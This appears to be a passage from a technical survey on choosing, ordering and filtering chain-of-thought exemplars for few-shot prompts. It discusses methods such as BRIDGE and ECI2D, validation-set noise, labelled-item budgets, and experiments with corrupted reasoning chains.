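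As on PaLM 2, a single task had a large effect. Nearly all the gain from the first selection came from tracking seven swapped objects, the task with the dancers. Accuracy on it rose from 62.3% with 58 correct chains to 95.8% with two of them, while the average for the other 15 tasks rose by 0.4 points. The two chosen chains also beat exemplars with answers alone, which had done best on this task in the earlier comparison, at 76.0%. Reasoning in the exemplars therefore helped on this task once the prompt contained the right chains, although the earlier comparison had suggested that it did harm.

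The rewriting step then produces more chains with the good layout. With those two chains in the prompt, the model solved all 75 labelled questions on this task, and the 75 new chains together scored 95.0%. Rewriting helped in a different way with completing brackets, where the first pool had only 15 chains. Selecting nine of them lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 49.2%, but with those nine as exemplars the model solved 45 of the 75 questions, and the new, larger pool scored 76.2%.

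BRIDGE's gain could come from better chains or from the extra questions it solves. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a version limited to questions the model had solved at the start. After two rounds it scored 83.1%, compared with 79.7% for the same restricted procedure without selection. Choosing and rewriting chains therefore adds three or four points even without new questions, and the newly solved questions seem to add about the same amount.

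However, two rounds of BRIDGE take about 5,000 model calls per task to build the prompt, while rewriting twice without selection takes 225. The computation needed to answer each new question then depends on the number of exemplars. The second selection, with 37 exemplars, was only 1.4 points less accurate than the second rewrite, with 65, so it may be the better place to stop.

Results for other models show how far the rewriting step can be trusted:

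| Target model | All correct chains | Two rewrites, no selection | BRIDGE, second selection | BRIDGE, second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.6% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.3% | 80.7% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.5% | 90.4% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Mistral Large | 84.8% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 82.8% |
| Mistral NeMo | 60.3% | 58.3% | 67.6% | 59.2% |

With both Mistral models, putting the whole rewritten pool into the prompt lowered accuracy by five points or more, and selecting exemplars from that pool raised it by more than the loss. Mistral Large scored 100% on object tracking with the selected exemplars and 57% with all the rewritten ones. These models seem to perform poorly when the prompt is long and contains many exemplars, even good ones. For Mistral Large, selection improved on plain rewriting by only one point, so the large gain for Gemini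 1.5 Pro is not typical.

BRIDGE also helped with writing database queries, where the program checks an answer by running the query and comparing the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 60.1% of the queries right with four hand-written exemplars. Adding all of the model's own correct chains lowered this to 59.1%, but two rounds of BRIDGE raised it to 62.0%, using 128 labelled questions. Fine-tuning the model gave 61.3% with 4,096 questions and 63.8% with all 9,428. The fine-tuned models wrote the query directly, without a reasoning chain, so the comparison probably understates what fine-tuning could do.

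### When similar questions need different methods

Picking the most similar questions is perhaps the most natural rule, and it works well for sorting texts into categories. Chung and colleagues tested it on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories, and on three reasoning tasks: geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels. For each new question they built one prompt from the most similar training questions and another from the least similar, and averaged the results over five models. The similar exemplars were consistently better on BANKING77, but on the reasoning tasks they did worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set.

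One of their geometry problems shows why. A right triangle has legs of 60 and 80, and the altitude to the hypotenuse divides the hypotenuse into two pieces. The problem asks for the length of the longer piece. The hypotenuse is 100, so similar triangles give 80² / 100 = 64. One of the exemplars rated as highly similar also has a diagram with right triangles and an unknown length, but its triangles all have 60° angles, so its solution halves a side of 24 twice to get 6. Halving doesn't help with the first problem. The embedding reflected the topic the questions shared, but the exemplar was useful only to the extent that its solution method carried over.

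In a classification task, two questions about a lost card probably belong in the same category, so the label carries over from one to the other. In a reasoning task, the method has to carry over, and a question's wording is a poor guide to the method it needs.

The experiment used solutions from the datasets, so it doesn't test a model's own chains. The order of the exemplars may also have affected the result, because the most similar one came first, furthest from the new question. Wan and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in one of their comparisons on BBH. They put all of Gemini 1.5 Pro's own correct chains in the prompt, with the most similar one last. This scored 79.1%, against 79.6% without the sorting. Prompts with only the ten or 25 nearest chains scored 78.6% and 78.4%. So using similarity neither helped nor hurt on these tasks. Comparing questions by the method they need might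 work better, but finding out which method a new question needs is a large part of solving it.

### Putting exemplars in a smooth order

The chosen exemplars still need to be put in order. Chung and colleagues found that, on reasoning tasks, the order matters more as the prompt gets longer. They suggest that each example should lead naturally to the next, as in a textbook, and they developed a way to measure this.

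An embedding model converts each exemplar, including its reasoning chain, into a vector. The sequence of exemplars then traces a path through the space of vectors, and the measure is how sharply the path turns. If eᵢ is the vector of exemplar i, the turn at that point is

θᵢ = arccos( (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖) )

and the total curvature of an order with n exemplars is the sum of the turns, Θ = θ₂ + θ₃ + … + θₙ₋₁. If three exemplars lie on a straight line and the path passes through them in sequence, the turn is 0°. If the path goes from the first to the third and then back to the second, the turn is 180°.

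Across random orders of 128 exemplars, total curvature and accuracy had a correlation of −0.55, so smoother orders tended to score higher. The researchers appear to have used five shuffles per set of exemplars, which is very few for estimating a correlation.

They then built smooth orders on purpose. Trying every order is impossible, and minimizing the angles alone could produce a straight path with huge jumps. Their program, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, gives each step from one exemplar to the next a penalty that combines its length with an estimate of how sharply the path would bend. Finding a path through all the exemplars with a low total penalty is a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for a short route through many cities. The program starts by always moving to the next exemplar with the lowest penalty, and then improves the route by reversing parts of it.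 This takes under a minute for 128 exemplars. Despite its name, the method only reorders exemplars that someone has already chosen. It needs no labels and no calls to the target model.

The researchers compared smooth orders with the original ones for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 14B on the three reasoning tasks, with 16, 32, 64 and 128 exemplars. Smooth orders scored higher in 18 of the 24 comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. The largest gain was 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 exemplars. The paper's introduction gives an average gain of 3.81%, but the differences in its results table average 1.6 points. The gain averaged 0.6 points with 16 exemplars, 3.0 with 64 and 1.1 with 128. Four of the five drops were in number theory, where both models already scored above 85%. On the detective novels, scores differ by multiples of about 0.65 points, which suggests a test set of around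 154 questions. The largest gains there were 2.6 points, which would be four more correct answers.

A smooth order also tends to put similar exemplars next to each other, which might be why it helps. To check this, the researchers made orders that kept neighbours close together but forced the path to turn sharply. Smooth orders beat these in all 16 comparisons on geometry and number theory, by 2.7 points on average, which supports the idea that the turns themselves matter. But the sharply turning orders also scored 1.7 points below the original ones, so most of the difference came from making the order worse than usual, and avoiding a bad order may matter more than finding an especially good one.

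All these experiments used the datasets' own solutions, so the effect on a pool of chains the model wrote itself is unknown. The question matters little for a short prompt, because three exemplars have only six possible orders and a builder with a validation set can try them all.

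## How many labelled items and exemplars are needed

Three numbers are easy to confuse when planning a prompt: how many labelled items the model attempts, how many exemplars the finished prompt contains, and how many labelled items are used to compare prompts. The number of exemplars is a poor guide to how many labelled items were used to build the prompt. For school arithmetic, Ye and colleagues had their models attempt 7,473 labelled questions but put only eight exemplars in each prompt. Wan and colleagues (2024) usually had three exemplars and 50 labelled items per task, and they used the same items for the model's attempts and for comparing prompts.

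### From labelled items to correct chains

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, one try at each of 20 labelled items gives about 12 correct chains. Further tries add more, but the number depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. The table compares two cases. In the first, the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. In the second, it has a 90% chance on ten questions, 50% on five and 10% on the other five, which also averages 60%.

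| Tries per question | Chains, equal difficulty | Chains, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 18.3 |

Real questions are more like the second case, where retries quickly become less productive. The first round produces 0.6 chains per model call, the second about 0.3 and the third about 0.2. If more labelled items are available, it is usually better to try them before retrying failures, unless the prompt needs hard questions.

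Some questions may never yield a sound chain. If the model can't work out a multiple-choice question, retries only add lucky guesses. If it can't work out a question with an open-ended numerical answer, every retry will probably fail. A wrong label can cause much the same repeated failures, so a question's label is worth checking after ten failed attempts.

When Wan and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on BBH with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average number of correct chains from 75 labelled items rose from 51 to 62. A second repeat raised it only to 64. On movie recommendation the count rose from 42 to 53 to 54, leaving 21 questions unsolved. On object tracking it rose from 58 to 60, then fell to 53. A builder who repeats the procedure should therefore keep the old chains for questions that the new prompt gets wrong.

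### How far to trust a validation score

If a prompt has a true accuracy of p, its score on n validation questions has a standard error of

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The table gives this for an accuracy of 70%. The last column shows how far the highest score among 32 equally good prompts would exceed their true accuracy, on average, if their errors were independent. This is about two standard errors.

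| Validation items | Standard error | Apparent lead of the best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 21.2 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 13.4 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 9.5 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 6.7 points |

The last column is too pessimistic because real prompts tend to get the same questions right or wrong, and those questions don't affect the comparison. If exactly one of two equally good prompts is right on a share d of n questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(d/n). With independent errors at 70% accuracy, d would be 42%, and the standard error with 50 questions would be 9.2 points. If d is only 10%, the standard error drops to 4.5 points, and the apparent lead of the best of 32 prompts drops from 13.4 points to about 6.5. That is still more than the 4.2 points that random search actually gained over random exemplars on PaLM 2.

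Studies of programs that optimize instructions have measured this effect, and the same arithmetic applies to exemplars. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated the effect from the differences between prompts on shared questions. With nine candidates and 100 validation questions, luck alone would give the winner a median gain of 2.6 points, and more than 4.6 points one time in twenty. On MATH problems, the winner of three candidates gained 6.0 points in validation, more than luck would usually produce, and 4.4 points on the test set.

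Very small validation sets can be badly misleading. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), an optimizer chose prompts for sorting bank customers' questions. With 16 validation items, the chosen prompts seemed to gain five points but were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt. Validation scores overstated the change by 6.6 points with 16 items and by 2.4 points with 256, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Six to nine candidates had tied for first place on the 16 items. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development questions right, but their scores on 120 new questions differed by 8.3 points.

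Choosing a prompt that won by luck doesn't always lower accuracy, however. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 138 distinct prompts that an optimizer had tried. The best prompt from each run seemed to beat the one the optimizer had returned by 2.1 points on the test data, but after correcting for selection the difference was −0.1. The candidates were practically equivalent, so the optimizer's choice didn't matter. A small validation set always makes the winner's score unreliable, but it lowers accuracy only when some candidates are clearly better than others and the search misses them. On the web-of-lies puzzle, good exemplars scored over 30 points more than random ones, and 50 questions are plenty to detect that difference. Large gaps like this may be why search helped most on a few tasks.

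### The bias from using items twice

Both Wan studies compared prompts on the same items that supplied the exemplars. This saves labels but lets the model copy some answers from the prompt. If there are 50 items and the model would get 90% of the exemplars' questions right anyway, copying adds at most 0.3 correct answers (0.6 percentage points) with three exemplars, and up to 2.5 correct answers (five percentage points) with 25. This bias favours longer prompts, so a search that compares prompts of different lengths may pick one that is too long.

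The program can avoid this without more labels by leaving an exemplar out of the prompt whenever it scores that same question. But the prompt is then one exemplar shorter for those questions, and the provider can reuse less stored computation.

With only three exemplars, the bias seems to have done little harm. Wan and colleagues (2024) found that in every case they studied, validation scores exceeded test scores by less for optimized exemplars than for optimized instructions. On MMLU, optimizing instructions raised validation scores at least as much as optimizing exemplars did, but less of the gain carried over to the test questions.

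### A few exemplars do most of the work

More exemplars often raise accuracy, but the extra ones may not all help. A larger random set is also more likely to include the few that matter. If three of 42 chains are especially useful, a random set of five has a 32% chance of including at least one of them, and a random set of 20 has an 87% chance.

Wan and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro on three BBH tasks, by estimating the influence of each exemplar:

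1. They drew random subsets of the correct chains and measured validation accuracy with each subset in the prompt.
2. They wrote each subset as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every chain it contained.
3. They fitted a Gaussian process, the same kind of statistical model that BRIDGE uses, to predict accuracy from these lists.
4. They calculated how much the predicted accuracy changes as each chain's entry increases, and averaged this over the subsets they had tested.

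If ĝ is the predicted accuracy and e₁ to e_T are the tested subsets, the influence of chain j is

M(j) = (1/T) Σₜ ∂ĝ/∂e⁽ʲ⁾, evaluated at e = eₜ

The researchers then ranked the chains by influence and built prompts of increasing size, starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking. On naming geometric shapes, about ten of the best chains did at least as well as 30 of the worst. On working out what a pronoun refers to, fewer than 20 of the best did almost as well as all 42, and the gain of a few points from using all 42 may have been noise. On geometric shapes, accuracy levelled off and began to fall much earlier with the best chains first than with random sets, which kept improving almost to the full size of the pool. The results from random sets alone would suggest using every chain.

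The gap between the best and worst chains is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers appear to have ranked the chains and scored the resulting prompts on the same validation questions. Averaging also hides how chains interact. For example, two chains that demonstrate the same useful layout may each look unimportant, because either one is enough.

Results on separate test questions show the same pattern. Wan and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 80.0% with three random correct chains, 80.4% with all the correct chains, and 83.3% with three chosen by random search. Adding dozens of exemplars therefore raised the score by 0.4 points, much less than the 3.3 points gained by choosing a better three.

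### Why more exemplars can lower accuracy

Using more correct chains can make results worse, partly because a larger set contains more chains with an unhelpful layout, which the model may copy. On object tracking, Gemini 1.5 Pro did far worse with all 58 correct chains than with the best two.

A long prompt can also make the model more likely to answer in the wrong format. Honda and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did worse on academic benchmarks and made more format errors with hundreds of exemplars than with a few. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.3% on MATH problems with eight exemplars and 82.3% with 400. On GSM8K and GPQA, its scores changed by less than a point. The MATH test had only 100 questions, so the drop is about four questions, averaged over three runs.

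More exemplars helped on some tasks. On eight BBH tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 87.1% with eight exemplars and 91.0% with 100 or 150. But Honda and colleagues chose these tasks because the longer prompt had scored more than a point higher than the shorter one in a trial run, so the gain is not typical. They recommend trying both lengths on a small sample before committing to a long prompt.

### Label budgets in the main studies

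The table lists the labels that went into building the prompts. Test questions are extra.

| Study and task | Labelled items | What the labels were for | Exemplars in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues (2024), BBH | Usually 50 per task | Filtering chains and comparing prompts | 3 |
| Wan and colleagues (2025), BBH | 75 per task | Filtering chains and comparing prompts | 1 to 75 |
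| Wan and colleagues (2025), MATH, harder GSM8K, database queries | 128 per task | Filtering chains and comparing prompts | Chosen by search |
| Honda and colleagues, BBH | 100 or 150 per task | Having a model explain each answer | Up to 150 |
| Ye and colleagues, reading comprehension | 4,732 | Filtering chains | 3 |
| Ye and colleagues, GSM8K | 7,473 | Filtering chains | 8 |
| Ye and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | Filtering chains | 7 |

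The large budgets come from choosing new exemplars for every question. Ye and colleagues retrieved the exemplars most similar to each question, so a bigger pool offers closer matches. With Llama 3 8B, the filter kept 6,427 chains for GSM8K, and prompts drawn from them scored 81.9%. Randomly cutting the pool to 3,913 chains lowered accuracy to 79.2%, about the same as the 79.0% from eight hand-written exemplars. Qwen2.5 7B gained more from the full pool, scoring 91.6% against 87.0% with hand-written exemplars. These results show that pool size can matter when every question gets its own prompt, but not that a single fixed prompt needs thousands of labels.

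The developers of DSPy, a software library that automates this kind of prompt-building, offer rough starting guidelines for small labelled sets. With about ten examples, they suggest using chains that pass the filter without searching among them. With 50 or more, they suggest random search. For a longer search over both instructions and exemplars, they suggest having at least 200 examples to prevent overfitting.

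### Getting more from the same labels

Rationalization, which shows the model the answer first, turns nearly every labelled item into an exemplar, so 20 items give about 20 chains instead of 12. Honda and colleagues started from three exemplars with hand-written chains for each task, and GPT-4.1 did noticeably better with the resulting explanations than with answers alone. Rationalized chains also worked about as well as correct ones on most BBH tasks, so rationalization is a reasonable choice when labels are scarce.

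Another option is to use fewer labels for filtering, since Chung and colleagues found that even wrong chains were useful exemplars. If the model is right 90% of the time, filtering removes only one chain in ten, so it might be better to generate chains from unlabelled questions and keep the labels for validation. Nobody has compared these two uses of a fixed number of labels, and the experiments with wrong chains don't show that mistakes are harmless on every task.

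Labels from a related task may help too. Wan and colleagues (2025) built prompts from 128 questions in a version of GSM8K with larger numbers and tested them on ordinary GSM8K, where Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91.9% without exemplars. Using all the correct chains from the other task as exemplars lowered accuracy to 90.7%, but using a subset chosen by search raised it to 93.8%. Using all the correct chains from GSM8K also gave 93.8%. The differences are small because the model had little room to improve, but they suggest that selection matters more when the exemplars come from another task.

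### Compressing exemplars into a cheat sheet

A long prompt costs more for every question, so Honda and colleagues tried replacing 100 or 150 exemplars with a short summary. They gave GPT-4.1 all the exemplars, asked it to identify the ones that were hardest for it, and had it write a cheat sheet of specific advice for those, leaving out anything easy. The finished prompt contained the cheat sheet and two exemplars to show the answer format. The table gives average results for the eight BBH tasks on which long prompts had done better.

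| Prompt | Accuracy | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 exemplars | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 most similar exemplars, by embedding | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 exemplars | 90.0% | 2,036 |
| 100 or 150 exemplars | 91.0% | 42,461 |

The cheat sheet kept about three-quarters of the gain from the long prompt with about 5% of the tokens. On a task with logical expressions, input for the whole test set cost 6.5 cents with the cheat sheet and $1.20 with 150 exemplars, even with stored computation. The cheat sheet also took 159 seconds instead of 288. Looking up similar exemplars was nearly as accurate, but the program has to search the pool for every question.

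A cheat sheet is also easy to correct. On the pronoun task, the right answer is sometimes "ambiguous", but the sheet included advice to use common sense, so the model guessed who was meant. The researchers replaced that advice with an instruction not to rely on outside knowledge, which raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%. They had found the problem by looking at the model's errors, so a fair estimate of the improvement would need new questions.

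This method uses less context but doesn't reduce the number of labelled items needed, since GPT-4.1 still needed 100 or 150 of them to write the sheet. It also turns most of what the exemplars demonstrate into instructions. That could be a disadvantage on tasks like web of lies, where PaLM 2 followed the steps better when it had a layout to copy than when it had a description of them.

### A budget for a small project

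For a single fixed prompt, 100 to 250 labelled items seems a reasonable range. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the budgets above, and none of these studies tested it directly. With one attempt per item at 60% accuracy, 50 items would give about 30 correct chains, enough to form thousands of different sets of three. The other 50 to 200 items would be for validation.

With 150 validation items, a builder could compare about eight prompts of three to ten exemplars each. If the prompts are equally good and any two disagree on 10% of questions, the best of the eight will score about 2.6 points above their average by chance. A lead of five points or more over the average would probably be at least partly real. Testing 32 prompts would make a good one easier to find but would raise the lead expected by chance to about 3.8 points.

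With only 50 labels, it makes sense to use the same questions to build exemplars and to validate prompts, as Wan and colleagues (2024) did, while keeping the prompt short and removing each exemplar when scoring the question it came from. With 20 labels, the validation score is too noisy to detect any but very large differences between prompts. It would be better to read the dozen or so correct chains, drop any with bad reasoning and put a few of the rest into the prompt. A reliable accuracy figure also requires separate test questions, and even 200 of them leave a margin of error of about six points either way at 70% accuracy.

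## Experiments that alter the reasoning or move it to another problem

The correctness filter checks only a chain's final answer. Experiments can reveal more about the reasoning, for instance by replacing a chain with an unrelated one or by trying its method on another problem with a known answer. Ye and colleagues turned the second idea into a stricter filter, which improved some prompts by several points and others hardly at all.

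### Turning a chain into a program

Ye and colleagues call their method ECI2D, short for Executable Causal Intervention for Demonstrations Distillation. For each labelled item it works like this:

1. The model writes a reasoning chain and a short Python program that does the same calculation. The ordinary correctness filter discards wrong answers.
2. An embedding model finds the 15 training questions most similar to this one, and a language model picks the three whose logical structure matches best.
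3. For each of these three neighbours, a language model inserts the neighbour's numbers into the program without changing the formula.
4. A computer runs the three adapted programs and compares the results with the neighbours' labels.
5. The chain enters the exemplar pool only if enough of the results are right.

If ŷⱼ is the program's result on neighbour j, yⱼ the label and N the number of neighbours, the rule in step 5 is

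(1/N) Σⱼ 1(ŷⱼ = yⱼ) ≥ δ

For mathematics, δ is 1, so the program has to work on all three neighbours. To answer a new question, the model gets the most similar exemplars from the pool, each with its chain and program, and an instruction to reply in words without code.

Here is one pair of problems from the paper, slightly reworded:

| | Original problem | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. What does she earn a day? | A farm produces 40 gallons of milk a day. The family uses 5, the calves get 10, and the farmer sells the rest for $3 a gallon. What does he earn a day? |
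| Program | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | (40 − 5 − 10) × 3 |
| Result | 18 | 75 |

Both results are right, so the chain passes its first check. The rectangle chain from the earlier worked example, which mistook the perimeter for the area, would probably fail. For a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and a length of 6, its program would give 20, but the area is 24. This mistake gives the right area for only one other rectangle with whole-number sides, 6 by 3, so the chain is unlikely to pass three times.

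### How many good chains the test rejects

Ye and colleagues present the duck and milk problems as an example of a failure. The model that adapted the program also changed the formula and got 40 − 5 × 3 − 10 × 3 = −5. The filter then discarded a good chain.

Their error rates give a rough idea of how often this happens. With Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, 1.5% of programs misrepresented the chain and 3.5% of adaptations went wrong. Human annotators disagreed with 5.6% of the neighbours. If every such error makes a chain fail, a sound chain passes all three checks with probability 0.985 × (0.965 × 0.944)³, or about 74%. About 61% of the chains with correct answers actually passed, so perhaps half of the rejected chains were sound.

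Losing 26% of the sound chains is reasonable where lucky guesses are common. On the hard five-option question from earlier, only 21% of the chains with the right answer are sound. A chain that reached the right answer by luck has a 0.2³ = 0.8% chance of also getting three neighbours right, if its luck is independent each time. Sound chains pass 74% of the time, so about 96% of the surviving chains would be sound. However, a shortcut that works on all the neighbours, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, would still pass.

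### Results on mathematics

The stricter filter cut the retention rate on GSM8K from 86% to 52% for Llama 3 8B and from 93% to 57% for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers then used the GSM8K pools to build prompts for several problem sets. SVAMP contains 1,000 elementary word problems with altered wording and structure. GSM-Symbolic fills GSM8K-style templates with new names and numbers, and its harder versions add one or two clauses to each problem. All prompts contained eight exemplars.

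| Test | Llama: hand-written | Llama: answer filter | Llama: ECI2D | Qwen: hand-written | Qwen: answer filter | Qwen: ECI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% | 81.9% | 82.1% | 87.0% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| SVAMP | 81.3% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 75.3% | 76.9% | 77.4% | 81.9% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| One clause added | 58.5% | 63.7% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 74.9% | 82.0% |
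| Two clauses added | 32.0% | 36.9% | 37.7% | 58.2% | 58.1% | 65.3% |

On GSM8K the gains over the answer filter were about 0.2 points. Accuracy on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 0.2 points when the pool was rebuilt with three random seeds, so these gains could easily be chance. Qwen's gain of 7.2 points on the hardest problems is far larger than that variation. The variation between seeds doesn't capture all the uncertainty, though, because GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 standard questions are made from 100 templates and so carry less information than 5,000 unrelated problems would.

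The pattern makes sense if the stricter filter selects for methods. On GSM8K, a new question often has a close match in the pool, and almost any correct chain for that match may work as an example. Longer problems have no such match, so the model has to adapt the chains in its prompt. But Llama gained only 0.8 points on the hardest problems, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Stricter filter or added code

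ECI2D picks different chains for the exemplars and puts a program next to each one. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers tested a control that adds programs but filters only by answer, and a version of ECI2D that leaves the programs out of the prompt. The table averages results over the five tests above.

| Filter | Exemplars contain | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
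| Correct answer | Chain | 68.8% | 81.0% |
| Correct answer | Chain and program | 66.5% | 80.4% |
| Works on neighbours | Chain | 68.9% | 84.2% |
| Works on neighbours | Chain and program | 70.0% | 84.9% |

The stricter filter adds 3.2 points for Qwen without programs and 4.5 with them. On the hardest problems, it raises Qwen's accuracy from 58.1% to 64.6% with chains alone, so most of the gain there does not depend on the programs. For Llama, the filter adds 0.1 points without programs and 3.5 with them. Half of those 3.5 points come from GSM8K, where adding programs to answer-filtered exemplars had lowered the score from 81.9% to 73.4%. The filter may have made the programs less harmful to Llama without improving the chains.

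Even the comparison between chains alone may be confounded, because ECI2D's prompt also asks for a program, which could change how the model writes its chains.

The smaller pool of exemplars doesn't explain the gain either. Randomly cutting Llama's answer-filtered GSM8K pool to the size of the ECI2D pool lowered accuracy on GSM8K, as noted earlier, and lowered it by 1.7 points on the hardest problems. A similar cut to the reading-comprehension pool lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The stricter filter therefore has to make up for the disadvantage of a smaller pool.

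When Ye and colleagues required each chain to succeed on five neighbouring problems instead of three, Qwen's pool shrank from 4,239 chains to 2,417, and its accuracy on the hardest problems dropped from 65.3% to 56.3%. It then scored 1.2 to 4.2 points below the ordinary answer filter on all five tests. Llama's scores changed much less. Ye and colleagues suggest that the fourth and fifth neighbours are less similar, so sound methods fail on them and the pool loses variety. If they chose three neighbours by looking at these test scores, the reported gains are somewhat too high. In any case, the number of neighbours needs to be chosen on a validation set, because changing it took Qwen from clearly better than the ordinary filter to clearly worse.

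### When the exemplars come from another dataset

For logical reasoning, Ye and colleagues built the pool from DROP, a set of questions about short passages, keeping only those that involve sorting, counting or dates. They used this pool on DROP and three BBH tasks.

| Model and test | Zero-shot | Hand-written | Answer filter | ECI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DROP | 74.9% | 76.5% | 75.0% | 80.9% |
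| Llama, understanding dates | 70.8% | 73.2% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Llama, counting objects | 73.2% | 86.0% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama, sorting words | 52.8% | 54.0% | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen, DROP | 74.7% | 79.2% | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen, understanding dates | 75.2% | 79.2% | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen, counting objects | 76.8% | 77.2% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen, sorting words | 22.0% | 29.2% | 22.0% | 24.4% |

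On date understanding, Llama scored almost 20 points lower with its own filtered chains than with hand-written ones. The hand-written exemplars came from the date task itself, while the model's own came from DROP, where questions about dates mostly concern historical events. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people write better chains than the model. Llama scored higher zero-shot (70.8%) than with its own chains, so exemplars from the wrong task can be worse than none. ECI2D recovered about half of the loss.

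DROP doesn't have this problem, because the pool comes from its own training questions. The answer-filtered chains also scored below the hand-written ones there, by 1.5 points for Llama and 6.5 for Qwen. ECI2D beat both, but adding programs without the stricter filter scored 78.0% for Llama and 79.2% for Qwen. This achieved half of ECI2D's gain over the answer filter for Llama and about five-sixths of it for Qwen.

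Everyday knowledge doesn't fit into a formula, so for CommonsenseQA the researchers let the programs call functions that a language model evaluates. One question asks what someone gave a friend she had to comfort, and the answer is "hug". The program scores each option with two such functions and picks the one with the highest score. On a question about what else a couple who kiss might do, the same program correctly picks "embrace". With these chains as exemplars, Qwen scored 82.6%, against 80.3% with the ordinary filter and 79.9% when answering directly with no exemplars. The gain over using no exemplars is a modest 2.7 points.

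### Replacing every chain with the same one

Chung and colleagues tested whether the reasoning chains in a long prompt matter. They took geometry exemplars from the MATH dataset and replaced every chain with the one from the first exemplar, keeping the questions and final answers the same.

| Model | Exemplars | Matching chains | Same chain throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16 | 57.6% | 57.6% |
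| Qwen3 8B | 128 | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 16 | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 128 | 73.1% | 70.6% |

The replacement made almost no difference with 16 exemplars, but with 128 it lowered the larger model's accuracy by 2.5 points. Chung and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from the chains when given enough of them. The scores suggest a test set of 479 questions, in which case the larger model answered 12 fewer correctly and the smaller model six fewer. These drops are weak evidence for the conclusion, especially since the order of exemplars alone can change accuracy in long prompts.

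In the same table, at least half of the benefit of a longer prompt did not depend on having the right reasoning in it. Going from 16 to 128 exemplars raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 9.4 points with matching chains and by 8.1 points with one irrelevant chain repeated 128 times. For the 14B model, the gains were 6.9 and 3.6 points. Even the small drop at 128 exemplars might not be due to the missing reasoning, because nearly every altered exemplar had a chain that contradicted the answer after it.

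Systematic errors seem to reduce accuracy much more. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* kept the answers correct but swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in GSM8K exemplars, and moved the dates in date exemplars by 30 days. Accuracy hardly changed with four or five exemplars, but fell by about half on both tasks with 40. On a coin-flip task with only two possible answers, false reasoning had little effect, but false answers made the model give the opposite answer more and more often.

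Unlike Qwen3, the models in that experiment had no special reasoning training, which may partly explain the contrast with Chung and colleagues' result. The type of corruption probably matters too. A model can ignore a chain about a different triangle, but it can copy the rule shown by 40 chains that all subtract where they should add. A model's own mistakes are usually more mixed. The risk for someone building a prompt is greatest when many chains in the pool repeat the same mistaken rule, and a large prompt makes the problem worse.

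Changes to an exemplar's question can also lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues added distracting statements to the questions in eight logic exemplars and shuffled the premises, but left the chains and answers intact. Accuracy on hard problems fell by 9.3% for Qwen2.5 14B and 4.9% for the 72B version. None of the filters for chains would detect these changes.

### What a successful transfer shows

A chain that passes ECI2D's test contains a method that works on several problems, but this doesn't prove that the model used the method to get its own answer. Ye and colleagues describe their filter as a conservative one that removes many unfaithful chains but doesn't identify the faithful ones.

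The test also runs on the program, not on the text that goes into the prompt. If the model corrects a mistake in the chain when it writes the program, the flawed text still passes. Annotators read 500 of the surviving GSM8K chains and found no incorrect ones, so this seems rare, at least on easy arithmetic.

Other experiments test more directly whether a model depends on its own reasoning, by changing a step and letting the model continue. For example, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changes "buys 3 more apples, 5 + 3 = 8" to "buys 7 more apples, 5 + 7 = 12". The model may continue with 12, correct the error, or ignore the change and answer 8. Only continuing with 12 clearly shows that the later text depends on the altered step. A model that corrects the error must have read the step, but it could also have had the answer from the start.

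Such tests can mislead if the answer stays in the text, because the model can copy it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly 98.7% of the time after reading corrupted reasoning with a correct answer line, but only 35.3% of the time after correct reasoning with a wrong answer line, because it was mostly copying the last line. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports a similar result when one model continues from another's chain on the same problem. When the second model had to answer immediately, its success on AIME came largely from chains that already stated the answer. Moving a chain to a different problem avoids this, since copying the old answer gives the wrong result.

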